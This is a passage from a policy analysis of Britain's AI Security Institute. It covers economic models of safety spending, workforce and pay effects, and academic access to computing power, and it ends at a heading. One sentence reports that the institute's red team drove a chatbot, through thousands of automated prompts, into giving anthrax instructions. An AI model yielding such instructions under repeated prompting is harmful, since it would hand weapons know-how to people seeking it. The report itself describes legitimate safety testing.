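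One other way to support the warning is to swap the weights, so that capacity is the more productive route to safety. The best split for near-substitutes then becomes £12 million for safety and £88 million for capacity. But that is an argument for closing most of AISI, and the committee wanted AISI to do more, so its position depends on safety and capacity being complements.

Complementarity also means that if a country spends nothing on safety, the result is zero however good its universities are. This rules out zero spending for the committee, which wanted Britain to lead the world in AI safety. Someone who cared a great deal about growth and very little about safety could still choose it, because *G* would outweigh everything else.

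Even if safety and capacity complement each other, a government still has to work out which is scarcer. AISI receives roughly a tenth of the British public money set aside for AI, and private investors put far more into capacity than into safety. In the United States, private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government put about $3.3 billion into non-defence AI research in the 2025 financial year, according to *Innovation Lightbulb*, a briefing from the Washington think tank CSIS. CNAS (2025), another Washington think tank, argued that commercial incentives alone leave some kinds of research underfunded. If safety is one of them, extra public money may achieve more there than in a field that investors already finance. This is less clear for Britain, which has much less private money, and for doctoral places, which private money does not usually fund in any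 country.

The budget need not be fixed either. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants public research on AI assurance, pointed out that medical research grants from the US National Institutes of Health increased biotechnology patents without crowding out private investment. That is a useful precedent for the effect on private investment, but it does not show whether one public programme displaces another.

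### Jones's model of existential risk

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, asked how much of its whole income a society should spend on safety. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, modelled people who divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk of extinction. The risk comes once, at the end of a period of about ten years. People should keep spending until the last dollar buys as much in added chance of survival as it would in consumption. Jones rearranged this condition into

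*s* / (1 − *s*) = *η* × *δ* × *V*.

Here *s* is the share of income spent on reducing the risk, and *δ* is the risk. The effectiveness of spending, *η*, is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 per cent. *V* is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. American agencies value a life at about $10 million, which is about 180 times what the average American consumes in a year, so *V* is about 180. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 per cent, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 1.8 per cent.

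The full model lets effectiveness change with spending:

*δ*(*x*) = (1 − *φ*)*δ*₀ + *φδ*₀*e*^(−*αx*).

When spending, *x*, is zero, the risk is *δ*₀. Spending can remove at most a fraction *φ* of that risk, and each further dollar removes less than the one before, at a rate set by *α*. In Jones's baseline, *δ*₀ is 1 per cent, *φ* is one half, and spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The baseline puts no weight on future generations.

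| Case | Best spending, share of GDP each year |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP eliminates only a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| Value of life of $5 million | 8.3% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% |

Jones then drew the uncertain inputs at random 10 million times, with the risk anywhere between 0 and 2 per cent. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP, and it was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the draws. In a third of the draws it was zero, generally because the risk was small and spending did little to reduce it. These proportions depend on the ranges Jones chose, so they are not the odds that a real government should spend that much.

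The headline shares are also hard to reconcile with the value Jones places on a life. Spending 15.8 per cent of income for ten years comes to 1.58 years' income, or about $134,000 per person at the $85,000 of GDP per head that Jones used. This spending reduces the risk of death from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, which is worth about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The mismatch arises because the calculation counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption.

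Charging people for all ten years has the same effect as dividing the risk by ten. The best level of spending in the baseline then falls to zero, and the 8.3 per cent that Jones gave for a risk of 0.5 per cent becomes the answer for a risk of 5 per cent. Jones cited a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the question. Very large spending is therefore still justified for those who trust that survey, but not at the cautious 1 per cent Jones started from. The Lords committee's estimate, that an existential catastrophe was "highly likely" not to happen within ten years, is compatible with both the survey's estimates and Jones's 1 per cent.

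In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley make an argument similar to Jones's. They argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already justifies much more government spending to reduce the risk of catastrophes, even without counting the interests of people in the distant future. An elected government could therefore use the argument, but it would still need to estimate how much a given sum reduces the risk.

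The assumption that matters most for national capacity is where the money for safety comes from. Jones took income as given, so safety spending in the model reduces consumption but never the number of scientists or computers. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) separated these effects by modelling an AI company that divides its compute among customers, safety research and research that makes its models more capable. Moving compute from customers to safety research doesn't change the pace of capability research, but moving it from capability research delays new models.

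In Gan's baseline, early safety work funded by customers cut a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe to 51 per cent, or a 25 per cent probability to 14 per cent. The best rule that also cut capability research lowered the probability by less than one additional percentage point. These numbers depend on Gan's assumptions about how effective safety research is, and charging a company's customers differs from taxing a country's residents. Still, this suggests that a government worried about crowding out should ask whether it can fund safety from general taxation before taking the money from research.

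### Adopting a technology before its harms are known

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman studied how quickly an economy should adopt a new technology. In their model, the technology raises productivity in many sectors but may prove dangerous, and society learns about the danger over time. If a disaster reveals the danger, some sectors may be unable to return to the old technology.

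A sector should therefore adopt when the extra output it gains now exceeds the expected loss from being stuck later. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) turns this into a threshold. If output with the new technology is set at 1, a sector should adopt only if the damage there after a disaster would be below

1 + (*ρ* − *g*ₙ) × [(1 − *k*) / (*μλη*) − *k* / (*ρ* − *g*ₒ)].

The old technology has output *k* and growth rate *g*ₒ, the new technology has growth rate *g*ₙ, and society discounts the future at rate *ρ*. The new technology is dangerous with probability *μ*. If it is, a disaster occurs at a yearly rate *λ*, and *η* (a different quantity from Jones's) is the probability that the sector cannot switch back.

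As a made-up example, suppose the old technology produces 80 per cent as much as the new one, their growth rates are 2 and 3 per cent respectively, and the discount rate is 5 per cent. Suppose also that the probability of danger is 10 per cent, the disaster rate is 10 per cent a year and the chance of being stuck is one half. The threshold is then 1.27, so society should keep the new technology out of any sector where the damage would exceed 127 per cent of its output. If reassuring evidence halves the probability of danger to 5 per cent, the threshold rises to 2.07 and more sectors can adopt the technology.

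If the new technology instead grows at 4 per cent a year, the threshold falls to 1.13. In the paper's model, faster progress can be a reason for slower adoption when the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, because a sector that cannot switch back is stuck with harm that also grows faster. The best policy is to adopt slowly at first and speed up as years pass without a disaster.

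In the model, companies adopt AI too early because they do not bear all the damage. A rule that treats every sector alike helps but is generally not enough. Quartz's *The economic case for slowing down AI* reported that the authors tentatively preferred a tax on machine learning combined with restrictions in particular sectors.

A country can adopt AI slowly and still build capacity. For example, it could train researchers and build data centres while keeping AI out of power stations, which would be consistent with the model. Security evaluation could also shorten the delay in adoption if tests provided evidence that otherwise comes only with time. But tests may miss harms that appear only in everyday use, in which case delaying adoption would also delay learning about those harms.

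### The break-even approach

Because the inputs are so uncertain, an analyst can instead ask how well a programme would have to work to cover its cost. The American think tank RAND took this approach in *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* (2026). According to *Feitscontrole van een groot nationaal onderzoeks- en ontwikkelingsinvestering in betrouwbaarheid* (2026), a Society Speaks discussion page about the study, RAND used break-even analysis to test whether such an investment could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

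British departments value a prevented death at roughly £2 million, so to justify its cost, AISI's planned spending of £60 million a year has to save about 30 lives a year on average, or prevent damage of equal value.

| Event | Loss | Cut in its yearly probability that would cover AISI's cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 deaths | £2 billion | 3 percentage points |
| £20 billion of damage | £20 billion | 0.3 points |
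| 100,000 deaths | £200 billion | 0.03 points |
| Death of everyone in Britain | About £140 trillion | About one in 2.3 million |

The smallest event just reaches the Lords committee's threshold for a catastrophe, and preventing it would cover AISI's cost only if its probability without AISI were at least 3 per cent a year. For the largest event, the required reduction in probability is so small that no one could ever observe whether AISI had achieved it. Supporters can find this reassuring, but it also makes the case for AISI based on existential risk almost impossible to refute with data.

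These thresholds assume that each pound spent elsewhere would bring only one pound of benefits. If a pound of research grants brings two pounds of benefits, AISI has to do twice as well. The thresholds therefore rise with the value of the lost capacity, but even a tenfold rise would leave the required cut in the last row at about one in 230,000.

### One country pays and others benefit

The break-even table counts only British lives. If AISI made extinction less likely, people everywhere would benefit, and Britain has less than 1 per cent of the world's population. If every life is given the same value, AISI would cover its cost by cutting the yearly probability of extinction by about one in 270 million, a much smaller reduction than it would need if only British lives counted. A government that considers only its own citizens will therefore spend less than would be worthwhile for the world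 as a whole, and it may hope that other governments will pay instead.

Competition adds to the problem. In a 2025 study for RAND, Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon modelled the race to build AI with general human-level abilities as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going faster whatever the other does. They suggest that countries will keep an incentive to speed up until a shared understanding of the risks lets them coordinate. This explains too little safety spending better than it explains the excess that the Lords committee saw in Britain.

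Some of the benefit does stay within the country, however. A government that finds a dangerous AI ability first can protect its own hospitals and banks before the news spreads, and it employs people who can judge a developer's claims. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a paper for RAND, Jackson (2026) argued that managing AI risk well could itself become a national advantage. In Jackson's account, long-term success depends on the benefit left after subtracting the losses from accidents and misuse, so a slower country with fewer damaging failures could overtake the one that built advanced AI first. The argument rests on hypothetical scenarios, and it supports general resilience, such as backup systems and emergency planning, at least as much as the testing of frontier models.

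A country may keep more of the benefit of its safety spending if that spending makes its AI more trusted. The Federation of American Scientists warned that unreliable systems would reduce beneficial uses of AI, and Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that rushing untrustworthy models to market scares customers away. If so, safety work raises the value of commercial AI, and the two complement each other in growth as well as in safety. But buyers can also trust a model because an American or French institute tested it, so the trust argument does not show that each country needs its own institute.

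### What nobody has measured

Surveys estimate the probability of catastrophe, but they record opinion. The inputs that matter most to the dispute about capacity lack even survey estimates. No one has estimated *r*, which determines which column of the first table applies. Estimating it would require comparing safety results across countries with similar safety budgets but very different AI industries, and only a few countries have a safety institute at all. It would also require an agreed measure of safety results.

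How much risk the spending would remove is just as uncertain. No data support Jones's assumption that spending a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable risk. That sum is also too large to offer much guidance on the first £60 million, which could buy far more safety per pound than the average over the whole sum. Nobody knows what share of the benefit stays in the country that pays, or how much an extra pound of public money adds to AI capacity once private investors have made their choices.

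The size of the possible damage may be the easiest uncertainty to reduce. The American government has for years required insurers to put a price on hypothetical terrorist attacks, and *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, 2026) proposed the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers' estimates would fill in the middle column of the break-even table, but they would not measure how far an institute like AISI can reduce the probability of those losses.

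## Whether safety bodies drain or train the technical workforce

A state safety institute competes with companies and universities for machine-learning researchers and engineers. When AISI hires someone, British companies and universities lose only if that person would otherwise have worked for them. A researcher who would have moved to California is no loss to British industry, and a foreign researcher who comes to London for the job may be a gain. Where people work after AISI also matters, since most will spend much longer in their later jobs than they did there.

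| Stage | What would count as a drain | What would count as a gain |
|---|---|---|
| Training | AISI hires people who would have taught students, so fewer students train | AISI's grants pay for research posts that would not otherwise exist |
| Recruitment | The recruit leaves a British employer that cannot find a replacement | The recruit comes from abroad, or would have left Britain |
| Work | The recruit learns things that are useful only inside government | The recruit learns skills or builds tools that others can use |
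| Next job | The leaver goes abroad because of contacts made at AISI | The leaver joins or founds a British company, or teaches |

### Where safety skills come from

Moez Draief told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that work on commercial models often teaches the skills AI safety needs, and the careers of the AI Security Institute's early leaders support this. According to the institute, Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had led the governance team at OpenAI. Geoffrey Irving and Chris Summerfield, its chief scientist and research director at the time, had between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Britain evidently needed people with commercial experience, but they did not have to gain it at British-owned companies, since OpenAI is American and Google owns DeepMind.

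Work at AISI also gives people experience of commercial models, though from the outside. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described how AISI's red team, which attacks AI systems to find their weaknesses, sent a chatbot thousands of automated prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. But AISI's researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. They learn to attack and measure models, and people who want to learn how to build one still have to work for a developer. Draief's claim therefore holds better for some safety skills, such as designing safer training methods, than for others.

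Two years after the Royal Academy of Engineering warned that Britain could lose influence over standards unless it became a hub for AI, Dame Wendy Hall gave MPs a more hopeful view (Business and Trade Committee, *Oral evidence*, 14 April 2026). In 2023 Hall had complained of a "tunnel" of safety and security risks, but she now called AISI the best institute of its kind in the world and thought Britain could lead in AI assurance. If Hall is right, Britain gained influence over testing without owning a leading developer of language models. The Academy's warning may still prove correct in the longer run, because AISI recruited its experts from developers and will need more of them.

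Both witnesses thought people were Britain's main strength. Hall told MPs that "AI professors do not grow on trees" and that Saudi Arabia and other countries building an AI industry would try to recruit them. Lawrence said that about as many skilled people enter Britain as leave it, while the United States brings in very large numbers and Italy educates many who then emigrate. Lawrence thought the problem was how Britain used its people, because universities reward academics more for Nobel prizes and papers in *Nature* than for helping local businesses, and ministers listen too much to large technology companies.

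Neither professor mentioned AISI's recruitment as a problem, although one MP raised gaps in the talent pool. Nobody asked them about it directly, so their silence is only weak evidence that it isn't one. Still, they might have been expected to raise it, because Hall is a prominent critic of the 2023 policy change and both work in university departments from which AISI might recruit.

### Recruitment and pay

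AISI hires outside the normal rules of the British civil service. A regulator, the Civil Service Commission, requires government departments to recruit on merit through fair and open competition, but it can allow exceptions. One reason is that the civil service "simply struggles to recruit" in fields such as AI, according to the Commission's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*.

The Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes how AISI asked for help with hiring in 2024. The people AISI wanted were used to starting a job within a week of applying. The Commission responded with "class approvals", which let AISI make a number of exceptional appointments of an agreed type without asking permission for each one. In return, AISI had to put candidates through several technical and behavioural interviews and report regularly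 on whom it had hired. The Commission has since extended the method to other public bodies. This improves the state's ability to hire specialists, but AISI is no longer the only part of government that can compete for them in this way.

The Civil Service Commission's *Exceptions recorded under class/bulk approvals at and above Pay Band 2* (2025) lists 15 such appointments at AISI between April and October 2025, all at senior pay levels and for 24 months. Unlike AISI's recruits, everyone else on the list, including lawyers at the competition authority and academics advising the Foreign Office, was on secondment, meaning that an employer had lent them and expected them back. Secondments would limit any drain because the lender knows when the person will return, and the Lords committee had recommended more of them from industry and universities.

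Pay at the AI Security Institute (AISI) falls between that of universities and AI companies. Its *Expression of Interest*, an advertisement for technical staff, lists five salary levels, each made up of a base salary and a technical allowance. At the top level, the allowance is £70,395 of the £145,000 salary, or nearly half, and AISI pays it only because ordinary civil service pay would not attract these people. AISI also pays a pension contribution of about 29 per cent of the base salary. It advertised for a director and a chief research officer in June 2026 (*Director AISI*; *Chief Research Officer*), and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research posts in November 2026.

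| Post | Advertised salary |
|---|---|
| Turing research associate | £46,415–£52,494 |
| Turing senior research associate | £57,000–£59,000 |
| AISI, level 3 (lowest) | £65,000–£75,000 |
| AISI, level 4 | £85,000–£95,000 |
| AISI, level 5 | £105,000–£115,000 |
| AISI, level 6 | £125,000–£135,000 |
| AISI, level 7 | £145,000 |
| AISI director | £100,000–£162,500 |
| AISI chief research officer | £230,000–£240,000 |

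AISI's lowest technical salary is £6,000 more than the highest salary the Turing offered a senior research associate. The New York Times reported that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some called a government "tour of duty". Even a $2 million package is about ten times AISI's top salary below senior leadership. If pay were all that mattered, AISI would draw people from universities and public research institutes and hardly anyone from the leading companies. The critics' worry about a drain is more plausible for universities than for industry, although the Lords committee mentioned both.

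Some recruits are clearly a gain for Britain. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old American who leads the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI), chose it over a technology job in San Francisco after studying at Harvard. *Our 2025 year in review* (Beaumont, 2025) described the staff as experts "drawn from around the world", and AISI's careers page says it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas. It is unclear what share of the staff came to Britain for the job, and knowing this would largely settle whether AISI adds to the workforce.

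Security vetting, however, limits AISI's recruitment from abroad. The middle levels of clearance usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. AISI can bring in an American to test chatbots by attacking them, but for its most secret work it has to hire people who already live in Britain and could be working for another British employer.

### After AISI

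AISI's engineers built Inspect, free software for testing AI models that other national safety institutes and independent evaluators have adopted. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) argued that Inspect could lower the costs of new assurance firms, and that British firms would have an advantage because they could hire people already trained on it. This would be a clear case of safety work complementing commercial AI, but it is still mostly a prediction, and it depends on AISI's staff leaving for British firms.

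Few moves by AISI's leaders are publicly known, and most of those with a known destination were within government. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, became interim head of AI at the department that houses AISI, and Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced him, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. In September 2026 Leung became AISI's vice-chair and a security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). AISI lists Irving and Yarin Gal as its former chief scientist and former research director but does not name their next jobs. Moves within government keep expertise in the public sector rather than returning it to companies and universities.

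AISI's effect on other British employers depends heavily on where its staff go next, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose AISI has 100 technical staff, each of whom stays for two years, and half of them would otherwise have worked for British companies or universities. Those employers are then short of 50 people at any time. But 50 people leave AISI every year, and if 25 of them join British employers, there will be 250 former staff in such jobs after ten years. If what they learned at AISI made each of them 20 per cent more productive, they would make up for the missing 50.

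Suppose that five of those 25 go abroad each year instead, because AISI introduced them to American developers. After ten years British employers would be short of 100 people, and the 200 who did return would each have to be 50 per cent more productive to make up the shortfall. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the value of the safety work itself. But on these assumptions, where AISI's leavers go could matter more to British industry than how many staff it has.

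### One in 860

DSIT (2026) reported that AISI had grown to over 100 technical staff by the end of March 2026. *The New York Times*' figure of roughly 100 employees in all is probably a looser version of the same number, because AISI also employs policy and operations staff. The government's AI sector study published in 2025 estimated that about 86,000 people worked in AI-related jobs at British companies. AISI thus has about one technical employee for every 860 people in the industry.

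AISI's technical staff is also small compared with the number of companies in Britain involved in AI, which an MP on the Business and Trade Committee put at about 6,000. If AISI had hired each of its technical staff from a different one of these companies, about one company in 60 would have lost an employee.

Supporters of the drain argument can reply that many of the 86,000 build ordinary products with AI and could not do original research on frontier models. If only 1,000 people in Britain can do such research and 50 of them work at AISI, then AISI employs 5 per cent of the relevant workforce, more than forty times the share that the ratio implies. A simple count also leaves out the wider effects of losing one person, such as a professor who might have trained dozens of researchers over a career or a founder who might have employed hundreds of people.

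This reply is right that the ratio understates the possible loss. It is less certain that AISI employs so many irreplaceable people. Of the 15 appointments at senior pay in 2025, seven had "engineer" or "engineering" in the job title, and others were for a chief information security officer and a technical programme manager. Good engineers are hard to find, but a company can usually replace one more easily than a university can replace a leading professor.

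For the most exceptional recruits, the alternative to AISI was often an American company. Leung had already worked for one, and others declined multimillion-dollar pay packages from AI companies that few British employers could match. Keeping such people in London for two years is more likely to add to British expertise than to reduce it, even if they work for the state. If a few people matter enormously, the possible gain grows as much as the possible loss, because what they learn at AISI and the companies they may later start also matter enormously.

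Hall and Lawrence did not name any British research group that closed, or any start-up that failed, because AISI hired its leader. Such an example would be convincing evidence of harm.

### Grants, fellowships and secondments

The AI Security Institute (AISI) contributes to training outside its own offices mainly through grants. It puts their total at more than £15 million, for research "globally", so some of the money may go to researchers in other countries. If a researcher costs about £100,000 a year with overheads, £15 million pays for 150 person-years of research, as much as AISI's own technical staff supply in 18 months. If all of it were spent in Britain, the grants could offset a good part of what universities lose to AISI. The actual effect depends on how many recipients are British and would otherwise have had no funding, which the total does not show.

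Other government programmes train far more people. DSIT's TechFirst scheme has £187 million, about twelve times AISI's grants, to teach digital and AI skills from school upwards. The AI Skills Boost programme is meant to reach 10 million workers by 2030. Most of this training is basic, and a short course on using AI at work will not equip someone to replace an AISI researcher. These programmes therefore help with AI adoption but do little to ease the shortage of highly skilled researchers.

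AISI gives its staff five days a year for learning, money for conferences, and chances to publish and work with outside researchers. It also takes some people on secondment, though none of the 15 recruits on senior pay in 2025 came that way. Dame Angela McLean had urged more movement between industry, government and regulators, as well as better pay to attract technical civil servants. AISI has delivered the better pay, but there is much less evidence of regular movement in both directions.

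If AISI funded more research, the staff who test models would have less time for testing, because they are also the people best able to judge proposals. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to avoid becoming a research funder because that could overstretch its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. UKRI already has the staff and procedures to run grants, so the government could pay for more safety doctorates through UKRI without taking up AISI's time.

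The assurance industry may eventually employ more of these people than AISI does. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the network of organisations around AISI and the 2023 summit with creating 12,500 jobs. This is too generous, because the figure comes from a government report of November 2024, when AISI was a year old, and many of the firms are older than AISI. But if AISI accounts for even 1 per cent of those jobs, that is 125, more than its technical staff at the last official count.

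### Other causes of the shortage

Private-sector pay draws researchers away from British universities much more strongly than AISI does. A senior research associate at the Alan Turing Institute could earn about two and a half times as much at the top of AISI's scale, but about 25 times as much with a $2 million package from an AI company. Closing AISI would remove only the smaller of these incentives to leave.

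Companies may also move abroad. An MP on the Business and Trade Committee cited a 2025 DSIT study in which one in three British AI leaders were actively considering moving their bases, mostly to the United States. Lawrence warned MPs to be careful about who counts as an "AI leader", and many people who consider moving never do. But if a third of the 6,000 companies are considering it and one in twenty of those leaves, Britain loses 100 companies, as many as AISI has technical staff. Higher pay and easier investment in America would explain such departures even if safety policy played no part.

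Visas affect employers unequally. AISI can sponsor foreign recruits, but a start-up without a sponsorship licence must first apply for one. Immigration rules could therefore leave small companies short of staff while AISI fills its posts, which could be mistaken for a drain caused by AISI. DSIT also warns that the country could lose research talent through the unplanned exit of a research-intensive university, which it lists among its main risks. Hall said that cuts to American research funding and British restrictions on work with China were making international collaboration harder. Academics who cannot work with the best groups abroad have another reason to leave.

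Enrolment in American computing courses fell in autumn 2026, and press reports link the fall to AI and the loss of entry-level programming jobs. A British safety institute with about 100 technical staff cannot have caused it. In a few years, American companies with fewer graduates at home may recruit more heavily in London, or they may need fewer junior staff everywhere.

### When AI writes the code

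In September 2023 Jean Innes, the incoming head of the Alan Turing Institute, told the Communications and Digital Select Committee that coders were one of the "pinch points" in the labour market. Innes added that language models could also write code. At the same hearing, Lawrence compared software engineers to the scribes of the ancient world, whose skill gave them power over everyone who lacked it. By April 2026 Lawrence thought this power was ending, and told MPs that people could now create software "trivially" by talking to a machine.

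AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, so the ability to write code is becoming less scarce. Engineers still have to decide what to build and whether the result works, and Hall told MPs that people must check the software "every step of the way". If the shortage moves to these skills, AISI's effect on the workforce improves. Other employers can more easily replace the engineers it hires. Its staff also spend their time checking whether AI systems do what their developers intended, and hospitals and banks that rely on AI-written software will need people who can do the same. AI may take over much of the testing too, and the scarce skill would then be deciding which tests to trust.

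People have usually learned to check code by first writing a lot of it in a junior job. If those jobs disappear, Britain could have plenty of graduates but too few experienced engineers, and every employer would compete harder for those engineers. The AI Security Institute does little about this at present. In October 2026 it listed eight openings. At least four were general invitations to express interest, including one for a research director, and the specific vacancies included an engineering lead, a senior software engineer and a workstream lead. An institute that hires mainly experienced people relies on others to train beginners, and a few junior posts alongside its red team might add more to the country's workforce than another senior post.

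## University research and access to computing power

Researchers who stay at a university can study only the models that its chips can run. Developers train a language model by feeding it text and repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its predictions. The computing required is roughly proportional to the number of parameters times the amount of text, so a model ten times larger trained on ten times as much text needs about a hundred times as much computing. *Expanding Academia's Role in Public Sector AI* (Klyman, Bao and colleagues, 2024) puts the cost of training Google's first transformer, the design behind today's language models, at less than $1,000 in 2017. By 2023, Google needed almost $200 million worth of compute to train Gemini Ultra.

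Memory is another limit. Standard training methods need about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so training a model with 7 billion parameters takes about 112 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes on many data-centre chips. Running a finished model takes less memory per parameter, but a model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, still needs 13 of those chips. Researchers can pay to use a company's closed model over the internet, but they usually cannot retrain it freely or see how it works inside.

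A shortage of chips also makes researchers slower to correct mistakes. When OpenAI released CLIP, a model that links pictures with text, people attributed much of its success to its training method. Controlled experiments later showed that the method mattered less than people had thought. Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues (2024) argue in *$100K or 100 Days* that the field settled on one approach too soon because such studies took three years to appear, and that more small groups should be able to run them.

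### What academics actually have

In April 2024, Khandelwal and colleagues, computer scientists at Brown University, spent three weeks surveying academics about the hardware each person could use for a project, rather than what a whole department owned. They recruited people by word of mouth, on Twitter and through academic Slack channels. Fifty researchers at 35 institutions in several countries responded, and about 60 per cent were doctoral students.

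The typical researcher could use four chips for days, and some could use four for weeks or 8 to 16 for days. Only 10 per cent had access to the H100, then Nvidia's newest data-centre chip. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction with their institution's machines at three out of five or lower. The largest models require linking several machines together, which 41 per cent could not do.

Eighty-five per cent had no budget for renting cloud computers, which may reflect the high price of renting as well as a lack of money. A machine with eight A100s, an older data-centre chip, cost less than $200,000 to buy, while reserving a similar one from Amazon for five years cost about $650,000.

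The sample was small, and people who are short of chips may be more likely to answer a survey about them. The survey is also weak evidence about Britain, whose largest public AI machine had not yet opened. Still, the answers are consistent with what universities were buying at the time. Klyman and colleagues reported that Princeton announced a purchase of 300 H100s in the same week that Meta announced 350,000.

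Khandelwal and colleagues also timed short stretches of training on academic hardware and calculated how long full runs would take. Four A100s could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. Its developers had used 64 chips for three days, so the researchers' method needed less than 40 per cent as much chip time. The version with 6.9 billion parameters would take the same four chips 170 days. Academics can therefore train small models if they are patient, but frontier models remain out of reach.

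### Notable models and new doctorates

Until 2014 universities produced more notable AI models each year than companies did. In 2023 companies produced 51 and universities 15, according to Klyman and colleagues. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, lists 87 from companies in 2025, five from collaborations between companies and universities, and one from academia alone. Britain produced one notable model that year, and the United States produced 50.

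Epoch AI, the research group that supplies these counts, chooses the models by hand and keeps adding older ones, so the fall from 15 to one may not be exact. The counts also leave out most academic work, such as new theories, experiments on existing models and uses of AI in other sciences. But companies clearly took the lead in building large systems years before any government founded an AI safety institute.

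In 2011, people with new AI doctorates were equally likely to choose academia or industry, but by 2020 nearly 70 per cent chose industry. Klyman and colleagues think access to computing power is part of the reason, because ambitious researchers go where they can run large experiments. They have an interest in this explanation, since they work at a university institute that wants more public money for academic AI, but it is plausible because companies offer both better pay and more computing power.

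More recent figures are better for universities. Among new AI PhD graduates in the United States and Canada who joined industry, academia or government, the share going to industry peaked at 77 per cent in 2022 and fell to 65 per cent in 2024, according to Stanford HAI. The number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 over the same period, and Stanford HAI concludes that this challenges the story of a "brain drain".

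Government agencies together hired nine of the new doctoral graduates in 2024. Even if all nine had joined a safety institute, universities would have lost very few graduates to it. However, these figures exclude professors who leave universities and anyone in Britain.

### Britain promises, cancels and promises again

British ministers tried to narrow the gap with publicly funded computers. In March 2023 they announced £900 million for an exascale supercomputer, which can make a billion billion calculations a second, and for the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of machines that researchers and companies can use for free. That autumn the government launched a £300 million first phase of AIRR, which included Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge (UKRI, *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource*). Ministers promised AIRR another £500 million soon afterwards.

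In August 2024 the new Labour government shelved £1.3 billion of these plans, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. The exascale machine in Edinburgh lost £800 million and AIRR lost the additional £500 million. AIRR kept its first £300 million because that funding was already in place, according to City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite*.

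The department blamed "billions of pounds of unfunded commitments" left by the Conservatives. Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported that Peter Kyle, then the science secretary, told a parliamentary committee in November that the project "did not exist in the first place" because the previous government had never allocated money to it. Kyle had a political interest in blaming the Conservatives, and the University of Edinburgh had taken the promise seriously enough to build a £31 million facility, according to Times Higher Education. But the dispute was about whether the money existed, not whether it would be better spent on safety.

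Safety spending is also an unlikely cause, because closing AISI that summer would not have freed enough money to pay for the supercomputer. At £60 million a year, AISI's budget would take almost 22 years to reach £1.3 billion.

Coveney and Highfield (2024), in *The UK can't continue its shambolic stop-go approach to supercomputing*, blamed the lack of a long-term plan that could survive political change. Later events support this view. In June 2025, ten months after the cancellation, the spending review restored up to £750 million for a national supercomputer in Edinburgh. The UK government's *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) followed in July with more than £1 billion to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 AI exaFLOPS by 2030, which brought the total promised above the amount cancelled. (An AI exaFLOP is a billion billion calculations a second, at the lower precision that AI uses.)

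In April 2026 researchers could not yet use the promised machines. AIRR had about 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 1,024 Intel chips in Cambridge, the same as in July 2025, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The UK government's *AI Research Resource* page now lists Isambard-AI and Zenith, another Cambridge machine, as the two systems open to users. The Edinburgh supercomputer is due in 2027. Much of the expansion is still to come, as annual spending on AIRR will rise gradually to more than £300 million in 2029.

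Isambard-AI nevertheless changed what British academics could do. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the centre that runs it, said that researchers in Britain could not train a large language model from scratch before it opened, according to the University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer*. In its first year it served about 1,000 projects and 4,000 users, including companies. A group at University College London used more than half a million chip-hours to build models for Welsh, Cornish and other languages. (A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour.)

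Isambard-AI is still small by international standards. Switzerland, with about an eighth of Britain's population, has more than 10,000 H100s for academics. Stanford HAI estimates that the world had computing power equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, of which Isambard-AI holds roughly one in 3,100. World capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, whereas the promised twentyfold expansion of AIRR over five years is equivalent to 1.8-fold a year. Unless growth elsewhere slows sharply, Britain's public machines will fall further behind even if the government delivers that expansion in full.

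### AISI's claim on the machines

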